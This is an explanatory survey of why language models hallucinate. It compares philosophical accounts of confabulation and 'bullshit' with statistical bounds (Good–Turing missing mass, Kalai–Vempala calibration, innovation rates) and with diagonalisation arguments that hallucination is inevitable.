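Bernecker's own account defines confabulation by the origin of the apparent memory. When someone really remembers an event, a different experience would have led to a different memory. A confabulation lacks this dependence, either because there was no such experience or because nothing now connects the apparent memory to it.

He borrows an example from Martin and Deutscher, who introduced the causal theory of memory in 1966. Kent has a car accident, and a second accident wipes out his memory of the first. A hypnotist then makes him believe he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and the details happen to match the first accident exactly. Kent's belief is true, but he doesn't remember the accident, because his experience of it played no part in producing the belief.

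A causal link between an event and an apparent memory of it is not enough to rule out confabulation. For example, Jane is depressed and remembers every friendly encounter as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later recalls the dislike correctly. The meeting caused this apparent memory, but Jane would have had the same one if Jennifer had been kind.

In an earlier causal account, Sarah Robins sorted memory errors by whether the person had retained information from the event and whether the result was accurate. She classed confabulations as inaccurate and not based on retained information, which left no place for confabulations that are true by luck. Baysan (2018), in *Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure*, examines a version with three conditions for remembering: the event must have happened, the apparent memory must match it, and the right causal connection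 must link them. Robins holds that a state that fails all three is a confabulation, but Baysan argues that this does not follow.

Partial links are a more serious difficulty for causal theories. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, describes Smith, whose memory system is malfunctioning. Smith retains a real trace of talking to his wife yesterday, but his brain makes up the topic and the place, and by chance gets both right. Bernecker could say that Smith remembers the conversation and confabulates the details. That seems reasonable, but it makes confabulation a matter of degree, and since ordinary remembering also involves reconstruction, much of it would then be slightly confabulatory.

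### Unreliable imagining

Michaelian drops the causal requirement. According to the simulation theory of memory, the system that lets people imagine future events also constructs their memories, and remembering is imagining the past reliably. People confabulate when this system works unreliably. One patient with a severe head injury, asked about the previous day, said that he had won a race and received a piece of meat, which someone had put on his right knee. He had once been a runner and had injured that knee in a race, and his memory had combined these details in a way that was unlikely to produce a true account.

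Michaelian's theory separates confabulation from the false memories of healthy people by the reliability of the process that produces them. In the word-list task, people falsely recognise "sleep", which was not on the list, through the same process that correctly recognises many words that were. Michaelian calls this misremembering because the process is reliable despite the error. Confabulation comes from an unreliable process, even when the result happens to be true.

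Bernecker asks why imagining the past would be reliable if nothing connected it to the past. Michaelian answers that memories usually do draw on stored information, and that general knowledge limits what a person is likely to imagine. Predictions can be fairly accurate without a stored trace of the event they predict, so reliability without a trace is possible. But Bernecker and Michaelian mainly disagree about whether such cases should count as remembering, and the accuracy of predictions doesn't settle that.

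In 2018, Michaelian added a second level, the checking of apparent memories. A patient with unreliable memory but good checking will often reject what comes to mind, which Michaelian calls rejected confabulation. A full confabulator fails at both levels. Luck can also enter at each level, so the scheme has 16 combinations, and Michaelian admits that some may never occur in practice.

Michaelian also insists that reliability doesn't depend on what something should do or know. A coffee machine is reliable if it tends to produce drinkable coffee, and we can judge that without saying what the machine ought to know. His account therefore avoids the problem with Hirstein's fifth condition and is easier to apply to software.

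### Can confabulating do any good?

All of these definitions treat confabulation as a failure. Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, objected that definitions like Hirstein's overlook confabulation's possible advantages and fail to give sufficient conditions for it. Bortolotti (2017) develops the case for these advantages in *Stranger than Fiction*. She keeps the idea that confabulations are ill-grounded claims, and adds that the speaker doesn't know the facts that would support a better claim.

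One of Bortolotti's examples is Henry, a man with frontal damage who says he has been married for four months. Asked how he can have four children, he says they are adopted. In fact, he has been married for 30 years and the children are his own. The false adoption story lets him keep some accurate information, that he is married with four children, in an account that makes sense to him. She argues that confabulating can benefit patients' knowledge as well as their mood. Patients like Henry stay more confident and sociable than they would if they kept admitting ignorance, so they go on talking to people, which helps them hold on to what they still know and gives others a chance to correct them.

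She and Puddifoot call such errors epistemically innocent. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* explains the term by analogy with criminal law, where a defendant may escape blame because the act prevented serious harm, as in self-defence, or because they could not have done otherwise. Henry's case resembles both. He can't retrieve the truth, so his false answer should be compared with no answer.

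This argument is about the value of confabulation and does not define it. It also depends on the speaker having a sense of self to protect. A chatbot does not become isolated or lose confidence when it says "I don't know", so the argument gives no reason to prefer an invented answer from it.

### A birth date that happens to be right

Suppose someone asks a language model when an obscure sculptor was born. The model's training data contain nothing from which anyone could work out the date, but it correctly answers "14 March 1962". A blind guess at the day and month alone would be right about once in 365 tries. A test such as SimpleQA would mark the answer correct. The table compares this case with a wrong date that the model learned from a faulty document.

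| Account | Right date, absent from training | Wrong date, learned from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False memory | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Hirstein | Confabulation only if the model believes the date, is confident of it and should know better | Probably not, since the model had a source |
| Bernecker | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| Michaelian | Confabulation, if the process is unreliable | Probably not, since the source was at fault |

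Bernecker's account gives the clearest result, and developers could test it by training a second copy of a model on documents with a different date and checking whether its answer changed. Nobody can do this with a patient's past. The test also gives a sensible result when the model infers an answer. If an obituary said that the sculptor died on her sixtieth birthday, 14 March 2022, the training data would not state her date of birth, but the model's answer would still depend on that data. This fits Bernecker's account, which allows a memory's content to follow from the original content without repeating it.

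On Michaelian's account, the answer depends on how one describes the process. "Answering questions about people" may be reliable overall, while "supplying exact dates for people who are absent from the training data" almost never gives a true answer. The narrower description seems fairer here, but the theory has no rule for how narrow the description should be. Both accounts would also have to be extended somewhat to cover language models, because they are about apparent memories. Michaelian's is specifically about events in a person's own past, and a language model has no such past.

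Hirstein's requirement that the speaker believe the claim raises another problem. A model could be said to believe a claim if it uses the claim consistently, for instance by giving the same date when someone rewords the question and by using that date to work out the sculptor's age. An invented birthday would often fail this test. For example, one model gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. In that case, the model doesn't believe its answer, so Hirstein's definition excludes the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations.

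Confidence could mean the tone of the sentence, a percentage the model gives when asked, or the probability it assigns to the words. These can differ. For example, a model may output "14 March" without hedging while giving that date only slightly more probability than many others.

The requirement that the speaker should have known better is the hardest to apply to generative models. The standard for a patient is a healthy brain, but a base model has no healthy state to serve as one. Developers supply a standard of a kind when they train an assistant to abstain if unsure. If the assistant also has an internal signal that it lacks the answer and answers anyway, one could say that it failed to use information it had. Without such a signal, saying that it should have known better is a criticism of its developers.

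These definitions classify answers after the fact, and none of them predicts when a model will invent a date. Michaelian's comes closest to a prediction, since it implies that patients who routinely confabulate will have more inaccurate memories than healthy people. Robins doubts that anyone could easily check even this claim outside controlled experiments.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit". Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. According to the Frankfurt passage in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, bullshit need not be false, but the speaker misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, while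 "soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that language models produce at least soft bullshit, because the models can't care about truth and their makers designed them to produce text that looks truthful.

One reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent. This objection is strong against hard bullshit, which requires an intention, but weaker against soft bullshit, which a system could produce simply by lacking concern for the truth. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) adds that bullshitters understand the standard they ignore and could speak truthfully if they wanted to, whereas a model has no concept of truth to disregard.

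A more important problem for explaining hallucination is that this account counts everything a model writes as bullshit, including the lucky birth date, a wrong date, and the statement that Paris is the capital of France. It therefore can't explain why models usually get capitals right and obscure birthdays wrong. Hicks and colleagues claim that "bullshit" is a better guide to how these systems behave than "hallucination". The term does prepare users for fluent falsehoods, but it doesn't help them predict where these will occur. Post-training also complicates the claim that models are indifferent to truth. If developers reward correct answers, the truth has some influence on what the model writes, whether or not this counts as concern for truth.

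Pantsar and Fabry, in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (2024), reject the metaphors of hallucination, confabulation and bullshit. Researchers would lose little by giving them up, as long as they described each error directly. If a model gets a date wrong, for example, they could say whether the date was in the training data and whether the model's answer changes when it is asked again.

### Do models lack propositions?

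Mácha proposes a cause as well as a label. He argues that models represent words and pieces of words but have nothing that corresponds to a proposition, the true or false claim a sentence makes, so truth can't constrain what they write.

He distinguishes this from a problem with sources. True sentences aren't labeled in training text, and a myth, such as that humans use only 10% of their brains, may appear more often than its correction. But he thinks a model trained only on true sentences could still invent false ones. He uses "confabulation" for these confident claims that appear nowhere in the training data, and concedes it would be hard to show how common they are.

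Mácha considers several other explanations and finds them incomplete. One is the randomness with which models choose words. Developers can remove it by making the model always choose the most probable word, but he argues that this makes the model rigid and overconfident, and that a little randomness usually gives more accurate answers. Another is weak reasoning, which he treats as a consequence of the missing propositions. To conclude from "If it rains, the path will be wet" and "It is raining" that the path will be wet, a model has to represent the second sentence as true.

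The main evidence against Mácha's thesis is that simple classifiers trained on only a model's internal activity can tell true statements from false ones, often with success well above chance. If these classifiers really detect truth, it is hard to maintain his claim that the notion of truth never enters the process. A defender could reply that the classifiers might be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people assert a claim, or that the information might be present but have little effect on the answer. The second reply gives up most of the thesis, though, because it describes a control failure, which developers might fix by getting the model to use the information it already has.

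Mácha also objects to the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that propositional content is located in a model's middle layers. He argues that the proposal downplays how common hallucinations are, and that changes in post-training make such content unstable. The instability could be a real difficulty, but frequent errors don't show that the model lacks propositional content. Confabulating patients presumably represent propositions as well as anyone else does, and they still produce false ones.

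The thesis also has trouble explaining differences between models. A component that all current models lack can't explain why o4-mini makes far more errors on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, a model of similar ability that abstains more often, or why errors cluster on rare facts. Mácha is surely right that statistical patterns often coincide with the truth, as with the capital of France, but then how often a fact appears in the training text explains much of whether a model gets it right.

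He proposes representing simple propositions directly in the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model uses to represent words. This leads to the prediction that a model built this way should hallucinate less than an otherwise similar one trained on the same data.

### Answers without evidence

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, gives a mathematical version of a related idea. Let ŷ be a model's answer, R(ŷ) the state of the world that it describes, and V₀ a function that equals 1 for states that actually hold and 0 for the rest. A model is factual if

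V₀[R(ŷ)] = 1 for every answer ŷ.

A model is faithful if the same condition holds when V₀ is replaced with V̂₀, an estimate of V₀ from the model's evidence. A faithful model can still say something false if its evidence is wrong.

His first theorem is that an answer can be the most probable one, given the prompt and the training text, without being true. The proof compares two possible worlds that differ only in whether that answer, ŷ, is true. The prompt and training text are the same in both worlds, so the model gives the same answer in both, and in one of them it is false. A second theorem extends the result to training text that contains only true sentences. A model can write a new sentence that resembles the true ones without meaning the same as any of them.

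The theorems correctly show that nothing guarantees true answers, but they don't imply any particular error rate. The proof changes the facts while keeping the text fixed, whereas in reality the text would usually change too. Newspapers reported that Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election because he did win it, and they would have written something else if he had lost. Training text is therefore evidence about the world, even though the model never sees the world directly.

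Bouyamourn's remedy is evidential closure, a rule that every answer must mean the same as some claim for which the model has evidence. The lucky birth date breaks this rule even though it is true, just as it fails Hirstein's test for being well-grounded. To enforce the rule, Bouyamourn proposes a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune, in which the model learns which sentences paraphrase each other, generates candidate answers, and discards any that don't paraphrase its evidence.

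Unlike the definitions of confabulation, this requirement leads to a prediction that developers can test, which is that after pruning, the remaining false answers should come only from mistakes in the evidence or in recognising paraphrases. A strict version would also throw out sound inferences. Given a document with the sculptor's full date of birth, a model could restate the date but couldn't say that she was born before 1970, because that follows from the document without meaning the same thing. Bouyamourn sometimes describes the requirement more loosely, so that a model may say only what the evidence entails. That would allow the inference, but the filter would then have to check reasoning as well as wording.

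## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can infer from examples, goes further than Bouyamourn's theorems by giving an error rate. The central idea is that a good predictor of text has to leave some probability for facts it hasn't seen, and when it writes text, most of that probability goes to false statements.

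*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful because people write such sentences. But if a program makes up sentences like this, nearly all of them will be false, because nothing in its data shows who ate what.

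### Estimating what the data leave out

Suppose a training corpus contains 20 sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Seven give Albert Einstein's, five give Marie Curie's, two give a footballer's, and two give a mayor's. The other four come from the obituaries of four other people, whose birthdays each appear only once.

The missing mass is the probability that the next sentence from the same source will give a birthday that the corpus lacks. Nobody can observe it directly, but the singleton rate, the share of training sentences whose fact appears exactly once, estimates it. Here the rate is 4/20, or 20%, even though those four sentences cover half of the eight people. The method is called the Good–Turing estimate after Alan Turing, who originated it, and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

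It works because a sentence removed at random from the 20 has a 4 in 20 chance of being a singleton, in which case none of the other 19 gives the same birthday. So a fifth of the time, someone who had read the other 19 would learn a new birthday from the removed sentence.

If the source produces fact i with probability pᵢ, that fact appears exactly once in N sentences with probability N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N and summing over all facts gives the first line below. The second line sums each fact's probability times the chance that it appears in none of the N sentences.

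expected singleton rate = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

expected missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

The two differ by at most 1/N, but in any one corpus the estimate can be further off by chance. Kalai and colleagues show in the supplement to their 2026 paper that, with 99% probability, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln 400 / N). For 20 sentences this bound is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing, but for a million sentences it is about 0.6 percentage points.

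### Kalai and Vempala's bound

If about 20% of future sentences will give new birthdays, then to predict well, a model trained on the 20 sentences should reserve about 20% of its probability for such sentences. If it only repeated the corpus, it would give them zero probability.

Kalai and Vempala require only that the model be calibrated over whole claims rather than words. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for each group of claims to which it gives the same or nearly the same probability, that probability equals the average probability with which the source produces those claims. To measure miscalibration, they replace each claim's true probability with its group's average, add up the absolute differences between these averages and the model's probabilities, and halve the total so that it lies between 0 and 1.

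The argument then has three steps:

1. The source gives the unseen statements a total probability equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model gives them about the same total, and miscalibration can reduce this by no more than its own size.
2. The unseen statements include some facts and far more falsehoods.
3. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these facts from the falsehoods, so the facts get only a tiny part of the model's probability. The rest is hallucination.

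In words, the hallucination rate is at least the missing mass, minus miscalibration, minus a small term. With the singleton rate standing in for the missing mass, the full bound is

g(H) ≥ sr − Mis(g, p) − 3R/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ) / n)

Here g(H) is the probability that the model g writes a falsehood, sr is the singleton rate, and Mis(g, p) is the model's miscalibration relative to the source p. R is the largest possible ratio of facts to falsehoods, n is the number of training documents, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ.

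The "small term", 3R/γ, isn't always small. For 99% confidence, it is 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods. The term is negligible for a sentence about who ate what, where, when and why, because such a sentence has so many false versions. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the term 300/364, or about 0.82, so the bound would be useless for any singleton rate below 82%. A later theorem, described below, fixes this.

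Kalai and Vempala also show that no one can prove a much higher bound without further assumptions. Suppose a program gives each of the eight known birthdays a 10% chance and spreads the other 20% evenly over every birthday not in the corpus. It is a terrible language model, since it mentions the obituary subjects as often as Einstein, but it is almost calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

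The bound depends on several assumptions. The model writes without a prompt. Each document contains at most one claim, all the claims are true, and the documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The most important assumption is that, once the model has seen the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. (This version of the bound also needs them to have the same expected probability of appearing.)

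Most of these conditions make the model's task easier than it is in reality, and hallucination still appears even when the data contain no errors. But Kalai and Vempala concede that some features of real text could lower the minimum rate of hallucination. For example, a document that contains several related facts might help a model get each of them right.

The bound also implies different hallucination rates for different kinds of fact. If half of the training sentences about lunches report a meal that no other sentence mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. References to published papers rarely appear only once, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that false references must have some other cause, such as a model having too little capacity to store every reference. There is also no statistical reason for a model to get inequalities like 17 < 124398 wrong,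 since it could learn the rule that decides them.

### Writing a sentence and judging one

OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives a more general theorem, which covers errors of any kind. It relates writing to a task that sounds easier, which is looking at a finished sentence and deciding whether it is valid. The preprint calls this the Is-It-Valid problem. The notation is as follows:

- V is the set of valid sentences, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes.
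- p is the source of the training text, which produces only valid sentences.
- p̂ is the base model, and p̂(x) is the probability it gives to sentence x.
- err is the probability that the model writes a sentence in E.

For the judging task, half of the test sentences come from the source and half are random picks from E. The model itself serves as the judge: a sentence counts as accepted if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and as rejected otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of test sentences that this procedure gets wrong. Then

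err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often the model and the source produce accepted sentences. It is a weak measure of calibration, since it checks the model's probabilities at a single cut-off.

The proof is short. Half of the test sentences come from E and half from the source's text, so 2 × err_iiv is the share of E that the procedure accepts plus the share of the source's text that it rejects.

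Each error the procedure accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so if the procedure accepts 30% of E, the model must generate those errors more than 30% of the time. The model generates rejected sentences as often as the source does, to within δ. Some of these are valid, but each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The rest are errors. Adding the probabilities of the two groups of errors gives the bound.

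A version of the theorem with prompts works in the same way. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who never appears in the training data. The valid replies are the correct date, which the source would always produce, and "I don't know", so |V| is 2. The other 364 possible dates are errors, so |E| is 364. The table compares three models, assuming that the true date isn't 1 January.

| What the model does | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Error rate the theorem guarantees | Actual error rate |
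| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks any of the 365 dates with equal chance | 1 | 0 | At least 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always answers "1 January" | About 1 | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | None | 0% |

For the first model, the bound is almost exact. The other two are badly miscalibrated, and the theorem places no limit on either, although one is always wrong and the other never is. So a model must be miscalibrated to avoid these errors, but miscalibration doesn't ensure that it will.

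### Why models learn spelling but not birthdays

A model can learn to spell because valid and invalid spellings follow patterns. It may never have seen the sentence "Greatings. How kan eye help?", but it has seen the correct words thousands of times, and it can give the misspelled version a very low probability. Then err_iiv is close to zero and the bound requires no errors. (Since this is only a lower bound, it doesn't prove that a model *will* spell well.)

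There is no such pattern in birthdays. If the training data never gave a person's date of birth, no method of judging will do better on average than tossing a coin. Kalai and colleagues prove this by imagining that the true date is chosen at random after training has finished. This changes nothing, because the training process has no information about the missing birthday. By then the model has already fixed which dates it accepts. Whichever dates those are, the chance of rejecting the true date and the expected share of wrong dates accepted add up to 1, so the expected error on the judging task is exactly one half. The bound doubles this error, so unseen birthdays contribute their full probability, which is the missing mass.

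This gives a second version of the singleton bound. If each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, then with at least 99% probability over the draw of the answers and N training examples,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point, which replaces the 82 points in the 2024 bound. The next term is nearly 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. So if 20% of the birthday facts in a very large corpus are singletons, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, given the same mix of questions as in training. Users who ask about obscure people more often than the training text does should see a higher rate.

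This version also allows the training text to contain "I don't know", but that doesn't lower the bound. These examples don't count as singletons. A calibrated model abstains as often as the training text does, and when it does answer a question it hasn't seen, it still has to guess.

Letter counting is an intermediate case, because there is a rule but some models apply it badly. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out first. The preprint calls this kind of error a "poor model" problem. An older example is the trigram model, which chooses each word from only the two words before it. After "out of", it can't use the start of the sentence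 to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so if "she" and "he" are equally common there, it must be wrong at least half the time.

The theorem therefore covers both missing information and weak models, and model weakness might explain false references. But err_iiv is the model's own score on the judging task, so the theorem connects two properties of the same model. It predicts an error rate only if there is an independent reason to expect a bad score. The coin-toss argument provides such a reason for random facts, and the two-word window provides one for trigram models, but nobody has shown a comparable reason for references.

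The bound also matters only if δ is small, which there is good reason to expect after pretraining. If δ isn't zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted sentences by some number slightly above or below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would improve the model's predictions. Training rewards better predictions, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should already have made it.

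### Does giving up calibration help?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being miscalibrated. They replace calibration in their argument with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the total probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A model that only repeats its training data has an innovation rate of zero.

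If the training data are all true, every hallucination is an innovation. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse nearly always holds too. Let K be the largest number of facts there could be, and |U| the number of unseen statements. Then a model that innovates at all also hallucinates, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. They also bound the rate: with probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|))

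For birthdays, K/|U| is about 1/364, so with 90% probability, at least 97% of what the model adds to its training data is false. This bound applies even to a model that always answers "1 January", although the calibration theorems imply nothing about that model.

The proof of a second, more cautious bound shows why no strategy works. A model that spreads its probability thinly over unseen statements will mostly produce falsehoods, because almost all of those statements are false. It could instead concentrate its probability on one statement, but it has no basis for choosing a true one.

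This answers the question well within the theory's assumptions. Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. More training text doesn't help either, unless it reduces innovation. (Kalai and Vempala needed their extra assumption, about the expected probability of unseen statements, to rule out that possibility.) But the link from innovation back to missing mass is much weaker. Das and Srivastava's bound guarantees an innovation rate of only the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus miscalibration. With a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, that is at most 0.00002%, so Kalai and Vempala's bound is far more informative where it applies.

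The main weakness of this framework is that it counts a statement as a fact if the source could have produced it, and as a hallucination otherwise. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain is a hallucination. Instead of using this definition, Das and Srivastava had people and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a customer review. The texts came from simple models trained on 2,350 reviews, which choose each word based on the previous one to six words. The rate of failures closely tracked the innovation rate. But a fluent review of a meal that nobody ate would have passed, so the result is evidence about nonsense more than about plausible falsehoods.

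### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Testing Kalai and Vempala's bound on a commercial model is difficult. Outsiders rarely have the training data, and working out the probability of a claim means adding up every way of wording it. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore built small worlds in which they controlled the facts. ("Monofact" is another word for a singleton.)

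Their first experiment used 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated and trained bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the bound still held even though a model trained entirely on singletons hallucinated only about half the time.

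Part of this effect probably occurs because the models are weak. Once a bigram model has reached a director's name, it no longer has access to the film's title, so it can easily attach the wrong genre and year. Miao and Kearns note that models with a longer memory hallucinate less, although the relationship between hallucination and the singleton rate looks the same.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some randomly chosen training examples twice, while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Repeating 312 of 5,000 examples, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, with the largest effect where singletons were common. Repeating all 5,000 had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged. They suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about some true facts, so it less often generates the statements it is uncertain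 about, which include its falsehoods. This conflicts with developers' usual practice of removing duplicates from training data.

The third experiment came closer to real language models. Miao and Kearns wrote 10,000 biographies of invented people and used them to fine-tune (train further) four existing models, two T5 and two GPT-2, all very small by current standards. Lower singleton rates again led to less hallucination. With a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times towards the end of training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving without the repetition.

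But late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Early repetition lowered their hallucination rate by 8–10% but didn't lower T5's final rate. Using both removed the benefit for every model. These results are consistent with the bound, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but doesn't require it to. They do mean that a developer can't use the theory to predict whether repeating data will help. GPT-2 is also more closely related to today's chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to them.

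### Real facts are not arbitrary

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is false in general. Once a model has learned that Einstein was born on 14 March, it can rule out 364 other statements. The 2025 theorem solves that problem by treating each person as a separate question, but the answer to one question can still be evidence about another. For example, twins usually share a birthday, and a man who has eaten the same lunch every day for a year will probably eat it tomorrow.

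Kalai and Vempala partly allow for this with a relaxed version of the bound, in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The term 3R/γ then grows by a factor of r. When falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, r can be quite large before it matters. But they accept that, with enough predictable eaters, r becomes so large that the bound fails, and a model could learn their habits and hallucinate less.

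Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, take the objection further. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the model Claude Fable 5. No model could discover anything if every unseen statement were almost certainly false. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true, a model that generates such statements should make between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries for every hallucination there. If all the probabilities are one half, it should make one discovery per hallucination.

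On this view, singletons are useful as well as harmful, because the missing mass also contains undiscovered truths. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on records from a materials database as it stood in November 2024, using training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. The models then had to name materials added between then and September 2025, given the chemical elements, desired properties and crystal structure. Models trained on more singletons found more of the new materials. The same happened in a second task, proposing changes to DNA sequences.

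As both theories predict, hallucination also rose with the singleton rate when gpt-oss-20b had to name materials that the researchers had held back from the 2024 data. A further test ruled out variety alone as the cause, because discoveries still increased with the singleton rate when the 10,000 examples were always drawn from the same 5,000 combinations of elements. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the same data three or five times, miscalibration grew with the singleton rate and discoveries no longer increased.

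This is the best evidence so far that singletons matter in models of a realistic size, but it does not directly test the original bound. In the materials task, a singleton was a combination of elements, rather than a statement, that appeared once. Only an exact match counted as correct, so a different material with the right properties would have counted as a failure. The singleton rates were those of the fine-tuning sets. Neither this study nor Miao and Kearns counted the singletons in a large model's pretraining text and compared the result with the model's hallucination rate.

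### Base models and assistants

The calibration bounds apply to a chatbot only if it remains calibrated after post-training, and often it doesn't. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This is calibration over four options, which is much easier to measure than the kind in the theorem. They see the loss of calibration as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations.

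So the bounds don't make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system isn't calibrated. Separate proofs from the theory of computation are meant to show that hallucination is unavoidable in a stronger sense.

The statistical account explains how false statements arise in pretraining, but not why assistants still produce them after later training. According to OpenAI's web article, the stages after pretraining would ideally remove them. The preprint argues that they persist because tests reward guessing.

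The bounds for base models also can't predict the difference in error rates between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, which comes mostly from how often each model abstains.

### Which falsehood?

The bounds apply to a model's error rate and don't distinguish between wrong answers. This is reasonable for birthdays, since one wrong date is much like another, but it leaves out what makes most hallucinations convincing.

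In an example from OpenAI's preprint, three chatbots gave wrong titles when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The correct answer is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002, but named the right university. DeepSeek invented a thesis on algebraic methods in interactive machine learning, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama invented one on algorithms for learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007.

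The theorems would count all three answers equally as errors, but the answers are far from random picks among possible titles. Each fits the field and names a university where someone might well write such a thesis, and ChatGPT's shares several words with the real title. The theory assumes this plausibility when it restricts E to *plausible* errors. It does not explain how one plausible error becomes more likely than another.

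## Is hallucination mathematically unavoidable?

Kalai and Vempala's bound leaves a way out, because a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration and declining to answer. Two other families of theorems seem to close off this escape. One uses the theory of computation to show that every model gets some question wrong. The other concerns a learner that sees only valid sentences and has to produce new ones. The proofs are sound, but each uses its own sense of "unavoidable", and none of these senses is the everyday one. (Michał Karpowicz's impossibility theorem, about conflicts between four properties of a good answer, belongs with the multi-constraint accounts.)

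### A wrong answer for every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns one answer to every question, and the truth as a function f that gives the only correct answer to each. A model hallucinates with respect to f if it still differs from f on at least one question, however many correct examples it trains on.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It works in miniature with three models and three yes-or-no questions:

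| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | **Yes** | Yes | No |
| Model B | No | **No** | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Truth, by construction | No | Yes | No |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal: Model A's answer to question 1, Model B's to question 2 and Model C's to question 3. Each model is therefore wrong at least once, whatever it answers. (Here, each also gets the other two questions right.)

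The full proof does the same with an infinite list of models and an infinite list of questions. Every stage of a model's training gets its own row, so further training doesn't help. The proof works for any list of models that a program could write out. One such list contains all models that work within a certain kind of time limit, which according to Xu and colleagues includes every existing language model. A program can also compute the correct answers. To find the answer to question 57, it runs model 57 and changes that model's answer.

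A second theorem shows that each model makes infinitely many errors. If questions can have many possible answers, f can be defined so that its answer to question 57 differs from those of the first 57 models, and likewise for every other number. Model 57 is then wrong on question 57 and every later one.

The proof starts with the models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. It therefore shows that every model errs on some possible truth, but not that every model errs about the actual world. In this sense a pocket calculator also hallucinates, because there is a possible function on which 2 + 2 is not 4. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This step is weak, because a model only has to match the one actual truth, which nobody constructed to contradict the model's answers.

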